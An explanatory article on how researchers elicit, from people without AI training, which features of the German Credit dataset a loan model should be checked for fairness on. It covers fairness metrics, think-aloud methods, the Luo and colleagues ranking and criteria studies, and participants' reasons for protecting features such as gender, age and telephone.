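# What people without AI training want protected: eliciting and ranking features for fairness assessments

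## What is a fairness specification, and who usually writes it?

A fairness assessment checks whether an AI system treats people fairly. Lenders, employers and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial, and a model that learns from biased past decisions can repeat the bias. Before anyone can run the check, someone has to decide what "fairly" means for that system. Developers and regulators usually do this. In the past few years, some researchers have instead given the task to people with no training in AI, because these are the people the decisions affect.

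Suppose a 23-year-old woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses twenty facts about her, including her age, her savings, the loan's purpose and whether she has a registered telephone, and rates her "bad credit". To judge whether the model is fair, someone must first decide whom to protect, which might be women, young people or people without a telephone. They must also choose how to measure unfairness. One standard is that equal shares of men and women get good ratings, while another compares only the men and women who would repay. They must decide how large a gap to accept, since the gap in real data is almost never exactly zero. Closing one gap can widen another, so they also need an order of priority.

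Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to make these choices in *I think this is fair*, a ranking study from the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu. Each person's answers make up a fairness specification, which is a ranked list of features to protect, each with a metric and a threshold. A fairness metric is a formula that measures how unequally a model treats groups or individuals. A fairness threshold is the largest departure from the metric's ideal value that the person accepts.

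### Features, outcomes and procedures

A feature is one piece of information a model has about a person. Protected features are those that anti-discrimination law covers, such as age or gender. Sensitive features are not named in the law, but researchers treat them as risky because they may reveal a protected feature. The usual example in lending is foreign-worker status, which can indicate race. Every other feature, such as having a registered telephone, is unprotected. "Unprotected" describes only legal status, and a person may still object to a bank judging people by their telephones. Researchers do not all classify features the same way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists foreign-worker status as a protected feature, along with sex and age.

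Outcome fairness concerns who receives which decisions, while procedural fairness concerns how the decisions are made, which in these studies mostly means which features the model uses. For example, deleting gender from the model's inputs is a procedural measure, while counting how many women and men get a good rating is a check on outcomes. Deleting gender does not guarantee fair outcomes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called this kind of deletion ineffective because other features often carry the same information, so a model can in effect reconstruct the deleted one.

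There are two types of outcome metrics. Group fairness metrics compare groups, such as applicants under 25 and older applicants. Individual fairness metrics compare individuals, on the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Group averages can be equal even when one person is treated unjustly, and comparing individuals requires an agreed measure of how similar they are, which is hard to get.

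### Eight metrics

The ranking study offered its participants eight metrics, six for groups and two for individuals. In the formulas, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model rates a person "good credit", and $Y=1$ means the person's credit is actually good. $G=0$ is the protected group and $G=1$ is everyone else. $r_g(c)$ is short for $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g, c)$, the share of people in group $g$ meeting condition $c$ that the model rates "good credit".

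| Metric | Formula | Reading for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1)$ | Gap in how often the two groups get a good rating |
| Equal opportunity | $r_0(Y=1) - r_1(Y=1)$ | The same gap among people whose credit really is good |
| Predictive equality | $r_0(Y=0) - r_1(Y=0)$ | The same gap among people whose credit really is bad |
| Equalized odds | The larger of the equal-opportunity and predictive-equality gaps | Gap in good ratings among good risks or among bad ones, whichever is worse |
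| Outcome test | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=0) - P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=1)$ | Gap in how often a good rating proves correct |
| Conditional statistical parity | $r_0(L=l) - r_1(L=l)$ | Gap in good ratings among people alike in a legitimate respect $L$, such as savings |
| Consistency | $1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in N_5(i)} \hat{y}_j \rvert$ | How closely each person's rating matches those of the five most similar applicants |
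| Counterfactual fairness | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i, a_i) = \hat{y}(x_i, a_i')\}$ | Share of people whose rating stays the same when one feature changes from $a$ to $a'$ and all others stay fixed |

The ideal value is zero for the six gaps and 100% for the two individual metrics. A threshold of 5% therefore allows gaps of up to five percentage points and scores as low as 95% on the individual metrics.

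The table of ten invented applicants shows how far the metrics can diverge. The last column gives the rating the model would produce if the applicant were in the other age group and nothing else changed.

| Applicant | Age | Real credit | Model's rating | Rating with age group switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 25 | good | good | good |
| B | under 25 | good | good | good |
| C | under 25 | good | bad | good |
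| D | under 25 | good | bad | bad |
| E | under 25 | bad | good | good |
| F | 25 or over | good | good | good |
| G | 25 or over | good | good | good |
| H | 25 or over | good | good | bad |
| I | 25 or over | bad | bad | bad |
| J | 25 or over | bad | bad | bad |

This model satisfies demographic parity, since three of the five applicants in each age group get a good rating. It does badly on equal opportunity. It gives a good rating to only two of the four young applicants with good credit, but to all three of the older ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The third good rating among the young goes to E, whose credit is bad. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for this reason, since a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also objected that demographic parity rules out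 even a flawless predictor when two groups default at different rates.

The outcome test compares how many of the applicants rated good in each group deserve that rating. Two of the three young applicants do, as do all three of the older ones. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain that the usual inference is that if one group's loans turn out well more often, the lender has probably held that group to a higher standard. By that inference, the model is lenient towards the young, even though it turns away half of the young people with good credit. They also explain that the inference can fail because repayment rates may differ without discrimination if risk is distributed differently within the two groups.

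Counterfactual fairness is 80%, because the switch changes only the ratings of C and H. The model would fail a specification that pairs age with counterfactual fairness and a threshold of 10%, but it would pass one that pairs age with demographic parity, whatever the threshold.

Predictive equality came to the credit studies from research on criminal justice. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines it as equal detention rates across groups among defendants who would not have gone on to commit a violent crime. A false positive in that setting is one of these defendants being detained. In the credit studies, the positive result is a good rating, so a false positive is a bad risk who gets a loan, and a gap in predictive equality means that one group's bad risks get loans more often than the other's.

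Conditional statistical parity requires a further judgement about which features may legitimately influence a credit decision. The ranking study used job, savings, employment and credit history, and computed the gap separately for each. One screen of its software sorts the 200 test applicants by gender and length of employment. In total, the model gave a good rating to 124 of 145 men (86%) and 46 of 55 women (84%). Among people with more than four years in their job, women did slightly better than men, 93% to 91%. The two were level at 80% between one and four years, and women were ahead among the unemployed and the newly employed, 80% to 74%. Women trail overall because a larger share of them are in the bands with short employment. Whether these results show that the model is fair depends on whether one thinks length of employment is a fair feature to condition on, which the formula does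 not determine.

The counterfactual metric shares its name with a more demanding causal definition. Under the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), a decision is fair to a woman if it would have been the same had she been a man, including everything that would have followed from being a man, such as a different work history. The ranking study changes only the one feature and keeps the rest fixed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the opposite of this simpler measure, under the name Unfairness Score, as the fraction of people whose prediction would change. A model that does not take gender as an input automatically scores 100% for gender on the simpler measure, even if it relies heavily on features correlated with gender. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. If members of one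 race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them without ever recording race. Its pricing would get a perfect score on the simpler measure but be unfair under the causal definition.

Consistency derives from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which proposed that the difference in how a system treats two people should never exceed the distance between them on some agreed scale of similarity. Consistency uses a person's five nearest neighbours as a practical substitute for that scale. Its formula includes no group or particular feature, so its value is the same whichever feature a person attaches it to.

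Fairness metrics also conflict outside invented examples. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) tests one credit classifier against a long list of definitions. The classifier passed conditional statistical parity and the equivalents of equal opportunity and the outcome test, but failed demographic parity, equalized odds and the equivalent of predictive equality. Better engineering cannot always remove such conflicts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite a proof that, except in degenerate cases, no algorithm can produce risk scores that mean the same thing in every group and also have equal averages across groups, both among people who would offend and among people who would not. A fairness specification therefore includes a ranking, so that whoever repairs the model knows what to save first.

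### The German Credit dataset

Verma and Rubin's classifier, the ranking study and much other fairness research use the same bank records, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). The dataset lists 1,000 applicants, each with 20 features and a label of good or bad credit risk. Four features describe the loan (amount, duration, purpose, and instalments as a share of income). Seven describe the applicant's finances: checking account, savings, property, credit history, existing credits at the bank, instalment plans elsewhere, and any co-applicant or guarantor. The other nine are age, gender, job, length of employment, housing, years at the present address, number of dependents, telephone and foreign-worker status. Age and gender are protected, and researchers often treat foreign-worker status as sensitive. The remaining 17 features are unprotected.

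The records come from a regional bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that they cover only people who were granted a loan, so they hold no information about anyone the bank turned away. "Good" means that the borrower kept to the contract. According to the corrected version of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), 700 of the cases are good and 300 are bad, which heavily over-represents bad loans. That version also defines "telephone" as a landline in the borrower's name. The popular 1994 version is still one of the three most used datasets in the field, although it contains coding errors, one of which makes it impossible to recover a borrower's sex reliably.

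Anyone using the data has to make choices before applying any metric. The ranking study split age at 25 and treated the younger group as protected, whereas *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses four age bands. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page supplies a table of costs that treats rating a bad customer good as five times as bad as rating a good customer bad. Those are a lender's weights, and an applicant who was refused but would have repaid might set them differently.

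### Who makes the choices

People have to make the main decisions before the mathematics can be applied. Kusner and colleagues write that whether an attribute counts as protected "is taken as a primitive", meaning that somebody must decide which attributes are protected before their definition can be used. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure of how similar two people are, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision.

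The people who build or audit a model usually write its fairness specification, along with legal and compliance teams. They tend to check a few legally protected features with one popular metric and a threshold taken from law or custom. The ranking study reports that even experts struggle to decide which features to protect and which metrics to apply, and it cites a count of 109 published fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used.

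*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 18 people wrote their own fairness criteria, gives three reasons for involving decision subjects, the people about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision. First, people understand fairness in different ways, and a single metric can hardly express it. Second, existing metrics miss nuances that affected people can point out. Third, earlier studies found that people without AI training often have ideas of fairness that differ from expert practice. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may satisfy the experts' metrics and still be rejected because it ignores what the people it affects think is fair.

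These are good reasons to doubt that skill in building models gives anyone special authority over the choice, but they do not show that lay participants (people without training or professional experience in building AI) would choose better. Finding out how much lay participants' choices differ from those of experts requires a way of presenting features, formulas and thresholds to people who have never encountered them.

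## How do researchers find out what people without AI training want protected?

A survey can put one short question to thousands of people, but in the ranking study and the criteria study, researchers sat with one person at a time for an hour and a half or longer. They gave each person a working credit model and asked them to talk while choosing. This technique, called thinking aloud, comes from cognitive psychology, where the term has a stricter meaning than it usually has in studies of software.

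### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, people say whatever comes to mind while they do a task. Psychologists distrusted such reports for much of the twentieth century because they resembled introspection, which behaviourists had discredited. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that the critics failed to distinguish between reports of very different quality. On their account, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. People asked about something they never attended to have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

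Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbal report by how much processing happens between thought and speech. At Level 1, people voice a thought in the form it already has, such as a number in mental arithmetic. At Level 2, they first have to put something non-verbal, such as an image, into words. At Level 3, they also have to filter their thoughts or produce new ones. Drivers filter when they report only traffic hazards. People who explain why they did something often produce new thoughts, because the reasons may not have occurred to them at the time. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people who explained their own behaviour afterwards identified its causes no more accurately than observers did.

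Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head. The person mutters "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". These words are hardly coherent, but they show that the person has worked out 6 × 24 = 144 and then 30 × 24 = 720, and only has to add them. A polished account of how to multiply would be easier to follow but would reveal less about what happened. Because most people are used to explaining themselves to a listener, Ericsson and Simon recommend a few warm-up tasks of this kind before the real one.

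They also describe how explaining changes people's thinking. People who explain have to unpack their thoughts and check that the listener can follow, so they drift towards more orderly strategies that are easier to describe. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that plain thinking aloud did not change how well people did, whereas instructions to give extra information, such as explanations, improved their performance. Those studies used tasks that people can do well or badly, but a choice of features to protect has no correct answer. The meta-analysis therefore gives only indirect evidence that thinking aloud does not change such choices.

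A questionnaire records people's answers. Having them think aloud as they respond also reveals some of their reasoning, including options they dropped and terms they misread. *Tell Us What You Really Think* applies this method to riddles, one of which asks what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. The written answer "second" doesn't show whether someone thought it through or guessed. Similarly, in a fairness questionnaire, two people might both rank telephone third, one because a telephone seems irrelevant to repaying a loan and the other because newcomers to a country often lack one. The second person would probably also worry about length of residence, while the first might not.

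*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that speech during a decision yielded more material than later recall, and more insight into the intermediate steps, so asking people afterwards is a poorer substitute. Answers to leading questions are also weak evidence. Ericsson and Simon point out that people who are asked whether they used subgoals to solve a problem can say yes without consulting their memory. A description of a particular subgoal that fits the problem is much more convincing. By the same reasoning, "yes, I thought about age" counts for less than an unprompted remark about what a borrower's age does and does not indicate.

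Researchers who test software tend to use the think-aloud method more loosely. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* credits Boren and Ramey (2000) with noticing the gap between this practice and Ericsson and Simon's theory. The ranking study also used the method loosely, because its researchers asked follow-up questions to get people to elaborate. The reasons in its transcripts therefore mix passing thoughts with explanations given on request. This may not hurt a fairness specification, because a reason that someone has had to spell out is probably closer to one they would defend. But the study recorded opinions that people formed or refined during the session, and these may differ from what they would have said if asked on the street.

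### The ranking study

Luo and colleagues recruited 30 lay participants for the ranking study through social media and university channels. They wanted variety more than a representative sample, and the participants came from 10 nationalities and 11 types of profession. Fourteen had applied for a loan before. The group was young and well educated, with 19 people in their twenties and only one without a degree.

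Participants came in one at a time, for sessions that lasted about 110 minutes on average. They spent the first 15 minutes on consent forms and a background questionnaire. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them, because earlier work had found that people judge a system fairer when it decides in their favour. Before each of the three tasks, participants watched a two- to three-minute video on how to use the software. They could ask for help with the procedure at any point, but the researcher offered no opinions about fairness.

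The model was a logistic regression, a common choice in credit rating. It multiplies the value of each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{good credit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the applicant's feature values, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights, which the model learns from past cases. A positive weight raises the rating and a negative one lowers it, so even a newcomer can see roughly what the model relies on. The model's accuracy on the 200 test applicants was 0.76, which is modest, since rating everyone "good" would be right about 70% of the time.

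In Task 1, which took about 20 minutes, the researcher asked participants, "Which features do you consider crucial for assessing AI fairness?" They ticked as many or as few as they liked from a list of all 20 features and dragged them into order of priority.

The rest of the screen held information that they could use or ignore. A table showed the test applicants one per row, with their features, their real credit and the model's prediction. A panel explained in plain language how the model worked and what a protected feature is. Participants could also open four displays:

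- Two causal graphs, one for the training data and one for the test data, drew the features as points joined by arrows. Thicker arrows stood for stronger influence, and orange marked the protected features.
- A bar chart of feature importance showed the model's weights, in green where a feature raised the rating and in red where it lowered it.
- A set of pie charts showed how the training applicants were distributed on each feature.

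The researchers warned participants that all the information they saw could reflect biases in the data or the model. They did not single out foreign-worker status as sensitive, so that participants could decide for themselves whether it mattered.

Participants did use the displays in their reasoning. One saw in the pie charts that most applicants had one dependent and only a few had two. The participant concluded that the difference was small, that everyone has a family, and that the number of dependents was no reason to reject anyone. A questionnaire would have recorded only a tick next to "dependents", without this reasoning.

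In Task 2, which took about 55 minutes, participants went through their list and decided how to check each feature. They could pick one of the eight metrics or describe their own, which the researcher wrote down. The software extended a tool from *EARN Fairness*. For each metric, it showed a plain-language definition, the metric's strengths and limitations, a bar chart of the result and the full calculation. It also drew the applicants as small figures sorted into the groups that the metric compares. For example, for gender and equal opportunity, it sorted men and women by predicted and real credit and greyed out those whose real credit was bad.

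Participants then set a threshold, from 0% to 100%, for each pair of feature and metric.

**Task 3** took about 10 minutes. The researcher reminded participants that metrics can conflict, and participants could then reorder their pairs or leave them as they were. They therefore gave their final order after seeing how the model performed on the features they cared about. The session ended with a questionnaire about the software and the experience.

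The team transcribed the audio from the sessions and used the screen recordings to clear up unclear remarks. Two researchers extracted each participant's features, rankings, metrics and thresholds. The team then labelled the reasons participants gave. One participant said that a decision should depend on whether people can pay back the loan and not on their age, which the team labelled "Not relevant to context-specific decision-making". The researchers did five rounds of labelling and met after each one to settle disagreements and sharpen the definitions.

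### The four excluded participants

The published analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The other four understood fairness as judging everyone by their ability to repay. When asked which features were crucial, they chose those they thought a good model should use, such as the credit amount, existing credits and the checking account, and deliberately left out gender.

The wording of the question allows for this, because a feature "crucial for assessing AI fairness" can be one on which the model must not discriminate or one on which a fair decision should rest. A tick next to "checking account" from one of these four meant nearly the opposite of a tick next to "gender" from most of the others, so adding them up would have produced totals with no clear meaning. For a related reason, the researchers also dropped part of the data from three of the remaining 26, who wanted certain features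 kept out of the model's training altogether.

Leaving out four of the 30 people made the counts interpretable, but the counts then described only the 26 who approached the question the way the software assumed. Their choices can't be used to estimate how common that approach is. The first preprint, from 2025, reported on all 30, so its figures are not interchangeable with the later ones.

### The criteria study

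For the criteria study, Luo and colleagues used the same dataset and type of model, but let people define fairness before showing them how experts measure it. The 18 participants, eight men and ten women, had a mean age of 31, and twelve had received a loan before. Sessions took about 95 minutes, and participants again explained their reasoning aloud throughout.

The researchers first showed participants some sample applicants, a sheet describing the 20 features, and an explanation of how the model worked and which features mattered most to it. They also explained what legally protected features are. Then they asked, "What does fairness mean to you?" and participants answered in their own words. The researchers handed out cards explaining the eight metrics only after this, and presented them as examples of how to measure an idea of fairness, not as reasons to change it. Participants therefore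 gave their first answers before seeing the experts' metrics, but after seeing the experts' list of features and learning which features the law protects.

Participants next turned their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. The software for this had four modules:

1. **Use an existing metric.** Participants picked a feature, decided which of its values to protect, and attached a metric and a threshold. They might protect people under 25 and also those over 65.
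2. **Combine metrics.** They could require all of several metrics or any one of them, give each a weight, or name one to fall back on if another proved impossible to meet.
3. **Build a new outcome metric.** They chose a probability and the conditions on it. One participant looked at how often the model gives a good rating to foreign workers whose real credit is good but who have paid late in the past.
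4. **Write procedural rules.** They could state that a feature must have no weight, or that it must matter less than another. A rule might say, for instance, that foreign-worker status must count for less than credit history.

The software scored the model by the share of procedural rules it obeyed. A model that follows three of five rules gets 60%, and it fails if the participant allows a shortfall of only 20%. When someone wanted a check that the modules could not express, a researcher programmed it immediately. Some subgroups that participants defined had no members in the data, so the software generated artificial applicants for them that resembled the real ones.

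With this design, the researchers did not have to exclude people who think fairness is about which features a model uses. It reveals less about how people rank features, because participants ranked criteria, and one criterion can cover several features. Thirteen of the 18 participants set some priority among their criteria, eight of them by stating how many criteria had to pass.

### Other ways of asking

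Both designs take a lot of each participant's time, and other researchers have used quicker methods. The simplest is a survey in which people **rate how fair it is to use each feature**, perhaps from 1 to 7. It can reach a large and representative sample, and sorting the features by average rating gives a rough public order. But participants don't have to choose between features. Someone can give gender, age and telephone the lowest rating, and the researcher won't learn which of them to fix first. The rating also covers only the fairness of the procedure, so a person who rates gender "very unfair to use" might still accept it as an input if that made outcomes for women more equal.

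In other studies, people **choose between models**. Luo and colleagues report in *EARN Fairness* that researchers have asked lay people which of two models discriminates more, or which of three they prefer when each follows a different fairness metric. These choices can show real trade-offs. Suppose model A has a gap of 2 points between men and women and 12 between age groups, while model B has gaps of 8 and 3. Someone who understands both and picks A is giving up nine points of equality by age to gain six by gender. But the researcher decides how the models differ. If every model treats people without a telephone alike, the choices can't show whether anyone wants those people protected.

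People can also **label single decisions as fair or unfair**. In one loan study that *EARN Fairness* describes, lay users labelled a model's decisions and adjusted the weights of its features, and the researchers calculated which metric this feedback improved. Concrete cases are easy to react to and may bring out objections that people could not state in general terms. But a single label is ambiguous. If someone calls it unfair that the 23-year-old woman without a telephone got a bad rating, they may be objecting to how the model treats age, gender or telephones, or they may just think she would have repaid. Researchers need many labels on varied cases to separate these reasons. Some unfairness also can't be seen in a single case, such as women getting good ratings less often than men.

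Luo and colleagues accept that such indirect methods take less mental effort, but object that people never see the metrics researchers then attribute to them. So in *EARN Fairness* they explained the metrics to 18 people and asked each for their top three, with thresholds and reasons, before teams negotiated a joint choice. This makes people's preferences explicit, but only their preferences among formulas. In the ranking study, people considered the features first, so they decided whom to protect before deciding how to protect them.

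**Forced-choice experiments**, also called conjoint experiments, extend the idea of choosing between models. Respondents see two imaginary models whose properties vary at random, such as whether each uses gender and whether each uses the loan's purpose, and they have to pick one. Over many pairs, the researcher estimates how much each property changes a model's chance of being picked:

$$\text{effect of ignoring purpose} = P(\text{picked} \mid \text{ignores purpose}) - P(\text{picked} \mid \text{uses purpose})$$

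The other properties vary at random, so their effects cancel out on average. The method makes respondents choose between properties, works with large samples and puts all the properties on one scale. Respondents also never have to say outright that they care about one group more than another, which may make their answers more honest.

The average can still mislead about priorities, because it mixes how many people want something with how much they want it. For example, ten respondents might each choose between two models, where each model has an even chance of using or ignoring gender, and likewise purpose. Six respondents decide by gender and consider purpose only when the two models treat gender alike, in which case they prefer the model that ignores purpose. The other four decide by purpose and want the model to use it. The six pick 62.5% of the models that ignore purpose and 37.5% of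 those that use it, so the effect of ignoring purpose is +25 points. For the four, the figures are 25% and 75%, an effect of −50 points. The overall effect is (6 × 25 − 4 × 50) / 10 = −5 points, which suggests a slight preference for using purpose, although six of the ten respondents would rather the model ignored it.

Ranked lists from the same ten people would show the two groups separately, and a recording of them thinking aloud would help explain why they disagree. But researchers cannot estimate from 26 or 18 volunteers how large such groups are in the population. The methods also partly depend on each other. A survey or conjoint experiment covers only the features its designer thought to include, and an open-ended session is one way to discover that people object to a question about telephones.

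## Which features do participants choose, how do they rank them, and why?

In the ranking study, 15 of the 26 participants put telephone on their list of features to protect, and four ranked it first. Only gender came first more often. Gender and foreign-worker status were each on 21 lists and age was on 20, so most people included the features that experts usually check and added others. Luo and colleagues report that the lists averaged 6.15 features and ranged from 1 to 11. Every one of the 20 features except credit amount was chosen at least once.

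### The lists

The table below covers the seven most common features. It counts the final lists, after participants had had a chance to reorder them.

| Feature | Lists | Placed first | Placed second | Placed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Foreign-worker status | 21 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Age | 20 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Telephone | 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Dependents | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loan purpose | 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
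| Length of residence | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The other three first places went to job, credit history and instalment plans elsewhere.

Many participants could choose a feature without ranking it high. Most chose foreign-worker status, but it was often only a moderate concern, and 11 of the 21 who chose it ranked it in their top three, compared with 18 of the 21 who chose gender. Only ten people chose loan purpose, half as many as chose age, but eight of those ten ranked it in their top three.

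Below these seven, job was on about nine lists, loan duration and housing on six each, and property and length of employment on five each. The rest were on four or fewer. These smaller numbers come from adding up the published lists, and one of them may be too low by one. Participants sometimes did little more than select the features they ranked low. They made 160 choices in all but attached a metric to only 128, and the 32 without a metric were all at the bottom of people's lists. One person listed at least ten features and chose metrics for just the first three.

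Luo and colleagues counted 25 of the 26 lists as mixing protected and unprotected features, treating foreign-worker status as protected. The number is 23 if only age and gender count as protected. Every list included at least one of the usual features (gender, age and foreign-worker status), although eight people ranked a different feature first.

The paper's text gives the number of participants who left out age as four, but six of the lists lack it, which fits the paper's own count of 20 for age. The shortest list, which contains only age, is misleading. The participant who made it also wanted telephone, gender and foreign-worker status kept out of the model's training, but the paper did not count this wish or similar ones from two other participants. One of those two had objected to telephone and length of residence. Counting all these objections would bring gender and foreign-worker status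 to 22 each and telephone to 17.

The length of the lists probably depends partly on how the researchers asked. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) gave 66 people a loan model and a panel that tracked its fairness by gender, age and marital status. People could add any of the model's other features to the panel, but very few did, and no more than three people added the same feature. Only two people removed one of the three defaults. These participants had 20 minutes and a panel that was already filled in, whereas those in the ranking study had an empty list, a researcher beside them and a question about which features were crucial. Someone who wouldn't think to add telephone to a filled-in panel may still tick it on a list of 20.

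### The reasons

Participants' most common reason for protecting a feature, given by 16 of the 26, was that it has nothing to do with repaying a loan. Luo and colleagues sorted what people said about their choices under 15 labels, nine of which applied to six or more people.

| Reason for protecting a feature | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrelevant to the decision | 16 | Age does not settle whether someone can pay the money back |
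| Protected groups deserve equality | 14 | Judging people by length of residence discriminates against immigrants |
| It is an inherent trait or a social label | 12 | People carry their age and gender around with them |
| It fails to capture relevant information | 9 | Whether someone left a phone number is just another data point |
| The model may be biased | 9 | The number of dependents could get too much weight |
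| It prejudges people's choices | 8 | No loan purpose is better than any other |
| It cannot show ability to repay | 8 | Some internet celebrities are very young and earn a lot |
| It gives a one-sided picture | 7 | Someone with a short residence may just have moved |
| A stable income matters more | 6 | People with a salary can repay whether or not they have children |

One person could give several reasons, so adding up the numbers would count some people more than once. The labels also overlap. Five of the nine (irrelevance, missing information, no guide to repayment, a one-sided picture, and the greater importance of income) are versions of the complaint that the feature gives a lender little of the information it needs. A remark about telephones could have gone under any of the first three.

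The objection to inherent traits is different because it concerns how the judgement affects the person being judged. Having a telephone may be just as irrelevant to a loan, but it isn't part of anyone's identity. One participant described age and gender as traits people are born with, and thought foreign-worker status was close enough to belong with them. This participant ranked the three highest because judging people by such labels was like "looking at others through tinted glasses".

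Some participants also wanted to protect a feature that is not usually protected because it could stand in for one that is. The participant quoted on length of residence compared it to foreign-worker status and said that it should not matter how long people have lived somewhere if they have a stable job and income. Length of residence is on ten lists, although neither the law nor the usual research practice singles it out. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022) reports the same argument about postcodes from workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan. One British participant objected to lenders inferring someone's community from where they live.

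Earlier research on individual features helps to place these reasons. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed eight properties that might determine whether people think it fair to use a feature in predicting crime. The eight are whether the feature:

- is reliable
- is relevant
- is private
- is under the person's control
- causes the outcome
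- feeds a vicious cycle
- makes outcomes more unequal between groups
- is itself a result of belonging to a sensitive group

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the empirical research, reports that respondents cared most about whether a feature was relevant, caused the outcome and was reliable. The idea of relevance comes from the legal rule that evidence must bear on the case. The ranking study's participants gave much the same reasons without a list to choose from, which makes it less likely that the earlier result came from the survey's wording.

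Loan purpose fits less well with the idea that people mainly object to features outside a person's control. Borrowers choose the purpose, yet eight participants objected to prejudging people's choices, which they thought the bank should stay out of. One said of purpose that "everyone have their own choices" and that nobody can say in advance whether one is better than another. This objection is about respect, and it would still hold if holiday loans defaulted more often than car loans.

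Others think a lender should judge what a loan is for. In the criteria study, one participant imagined two otherwise identical applicants, one who wanted a business loan and one who wanted to buy a television, and would give the business loan priority. So two people can both consider loan purpose important to fairness but want opposite things from the model.

### The less a feature should matter, the more it needs protection

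Most of these reasons follow from the rule that the less a feature should matter to a decision, the more it needs protection. Credit amount, for example, is on no list, presumably because a bank should consider how much someone wants to borrow.

The overall distribution of choices supports the rule. The dataset's seven financial features received about 21 of the 160 choices, while its nine personal features received about 119. The average personal feature therefore received roughly four times as many choices as the average financial one.

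The four excluded participants distinguished relevant from irrelevant features in the same way, but ticked the relevant ones. Many other people also start from the idea that ability to repay should determine loan decisions. When Nakao and colleagues asked 388 online participants how they had assessed the fairness of a loan model, 26% mentioned affordability, more than mentioned equality of opportunity (16%) or the fair treatment of individuals (15%). Someone who says that only affordability should count and someone who wants to protect the telephone feature may agree completely about what a bank should consider.

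#### Telephone

Irrelevance to a loan decision seems to be enough to get a feature onto a participant's list, but the top places usually go to irrelevant features that also mark out a group that has suffered discrimination. Telephone looks like the clearest case of irrelevance, since hardly anyone would defend it as a reason to refuse a loan. One participant called the question "just nonsense". Yet 11 people left it out, and of the 13 who listed both telephone and gender, ten ranked gender higher.

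Participants also judged the telephone question without knowing its history. They were told only that it recorded whether any telephone was registered for the applicant, whereas the UCI Machine Learning Repository specifies a landline in the borrower's own name. In the 1970s, a landline may have indicated a settled household with some money, and so may have helped predict repayment. Today, the answer seems to reflect whether the applicant took the trouble to fill in a box.

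A feature may be "relevant" because it predicts repayment in the data, or because it is a good reason to grant or refuse a loan. Someone who learned that borrowers with landlines repaid more often might take telephone off the list, because the bank's use of it was not arbitrary. Another person might move it up, because the bank would be favouring the better-off through a question that seems harmless. Participants in the ranking study were not asked about this, so the results do not show which kind of relevance they had in mind.

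#### Credit history

Under the rule, no participant should want to protect credit history, which records whether a person has repaid earlier loans. It appears about three times on the final lists, so the prediction mostly holds. Among the exceptions, participant P7 ranked credit history first and loan purpose second, ahead of foreign-worker status, gender and age. P24 ranked six financial and employment features at the top, with credit history sixth, and put age and foreign-worker status last. P1 ranked job first and credit history fourth.

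Luo and colleagues write that participants chose features such as job and credit history but ranked them much lower, for reasons to do with financial ability. That is mostly true of job, which ranked fifth or lower on six of its nine lists. It is not a very good description of credit history, which ranked first, fourth and sixth.

The published quotations do not show why P7 and P24 made these choices, but there are at least two possible explanations. They may have understood the task as the four excluded participants did, and listed the features a good model should use. If so, a few of the counts mix two opposite meanings even after the exclusions. Or they may have wanted to protect people with a bad record from being dismissed because of it, which would be coherent, since a past default can have causes that no longer apply and a bank's records may also reflect how it treated people before.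 In that case, the rule does not hold for everyone.

#### P16's swap

P16 gave the clearest statement of the rule, which is to protect features that should have less influence on the decision. Near the end of the session, P16 replaced credit history with age on the list of protected features, explaining that age "really does not matter" while credit history matters a little more.

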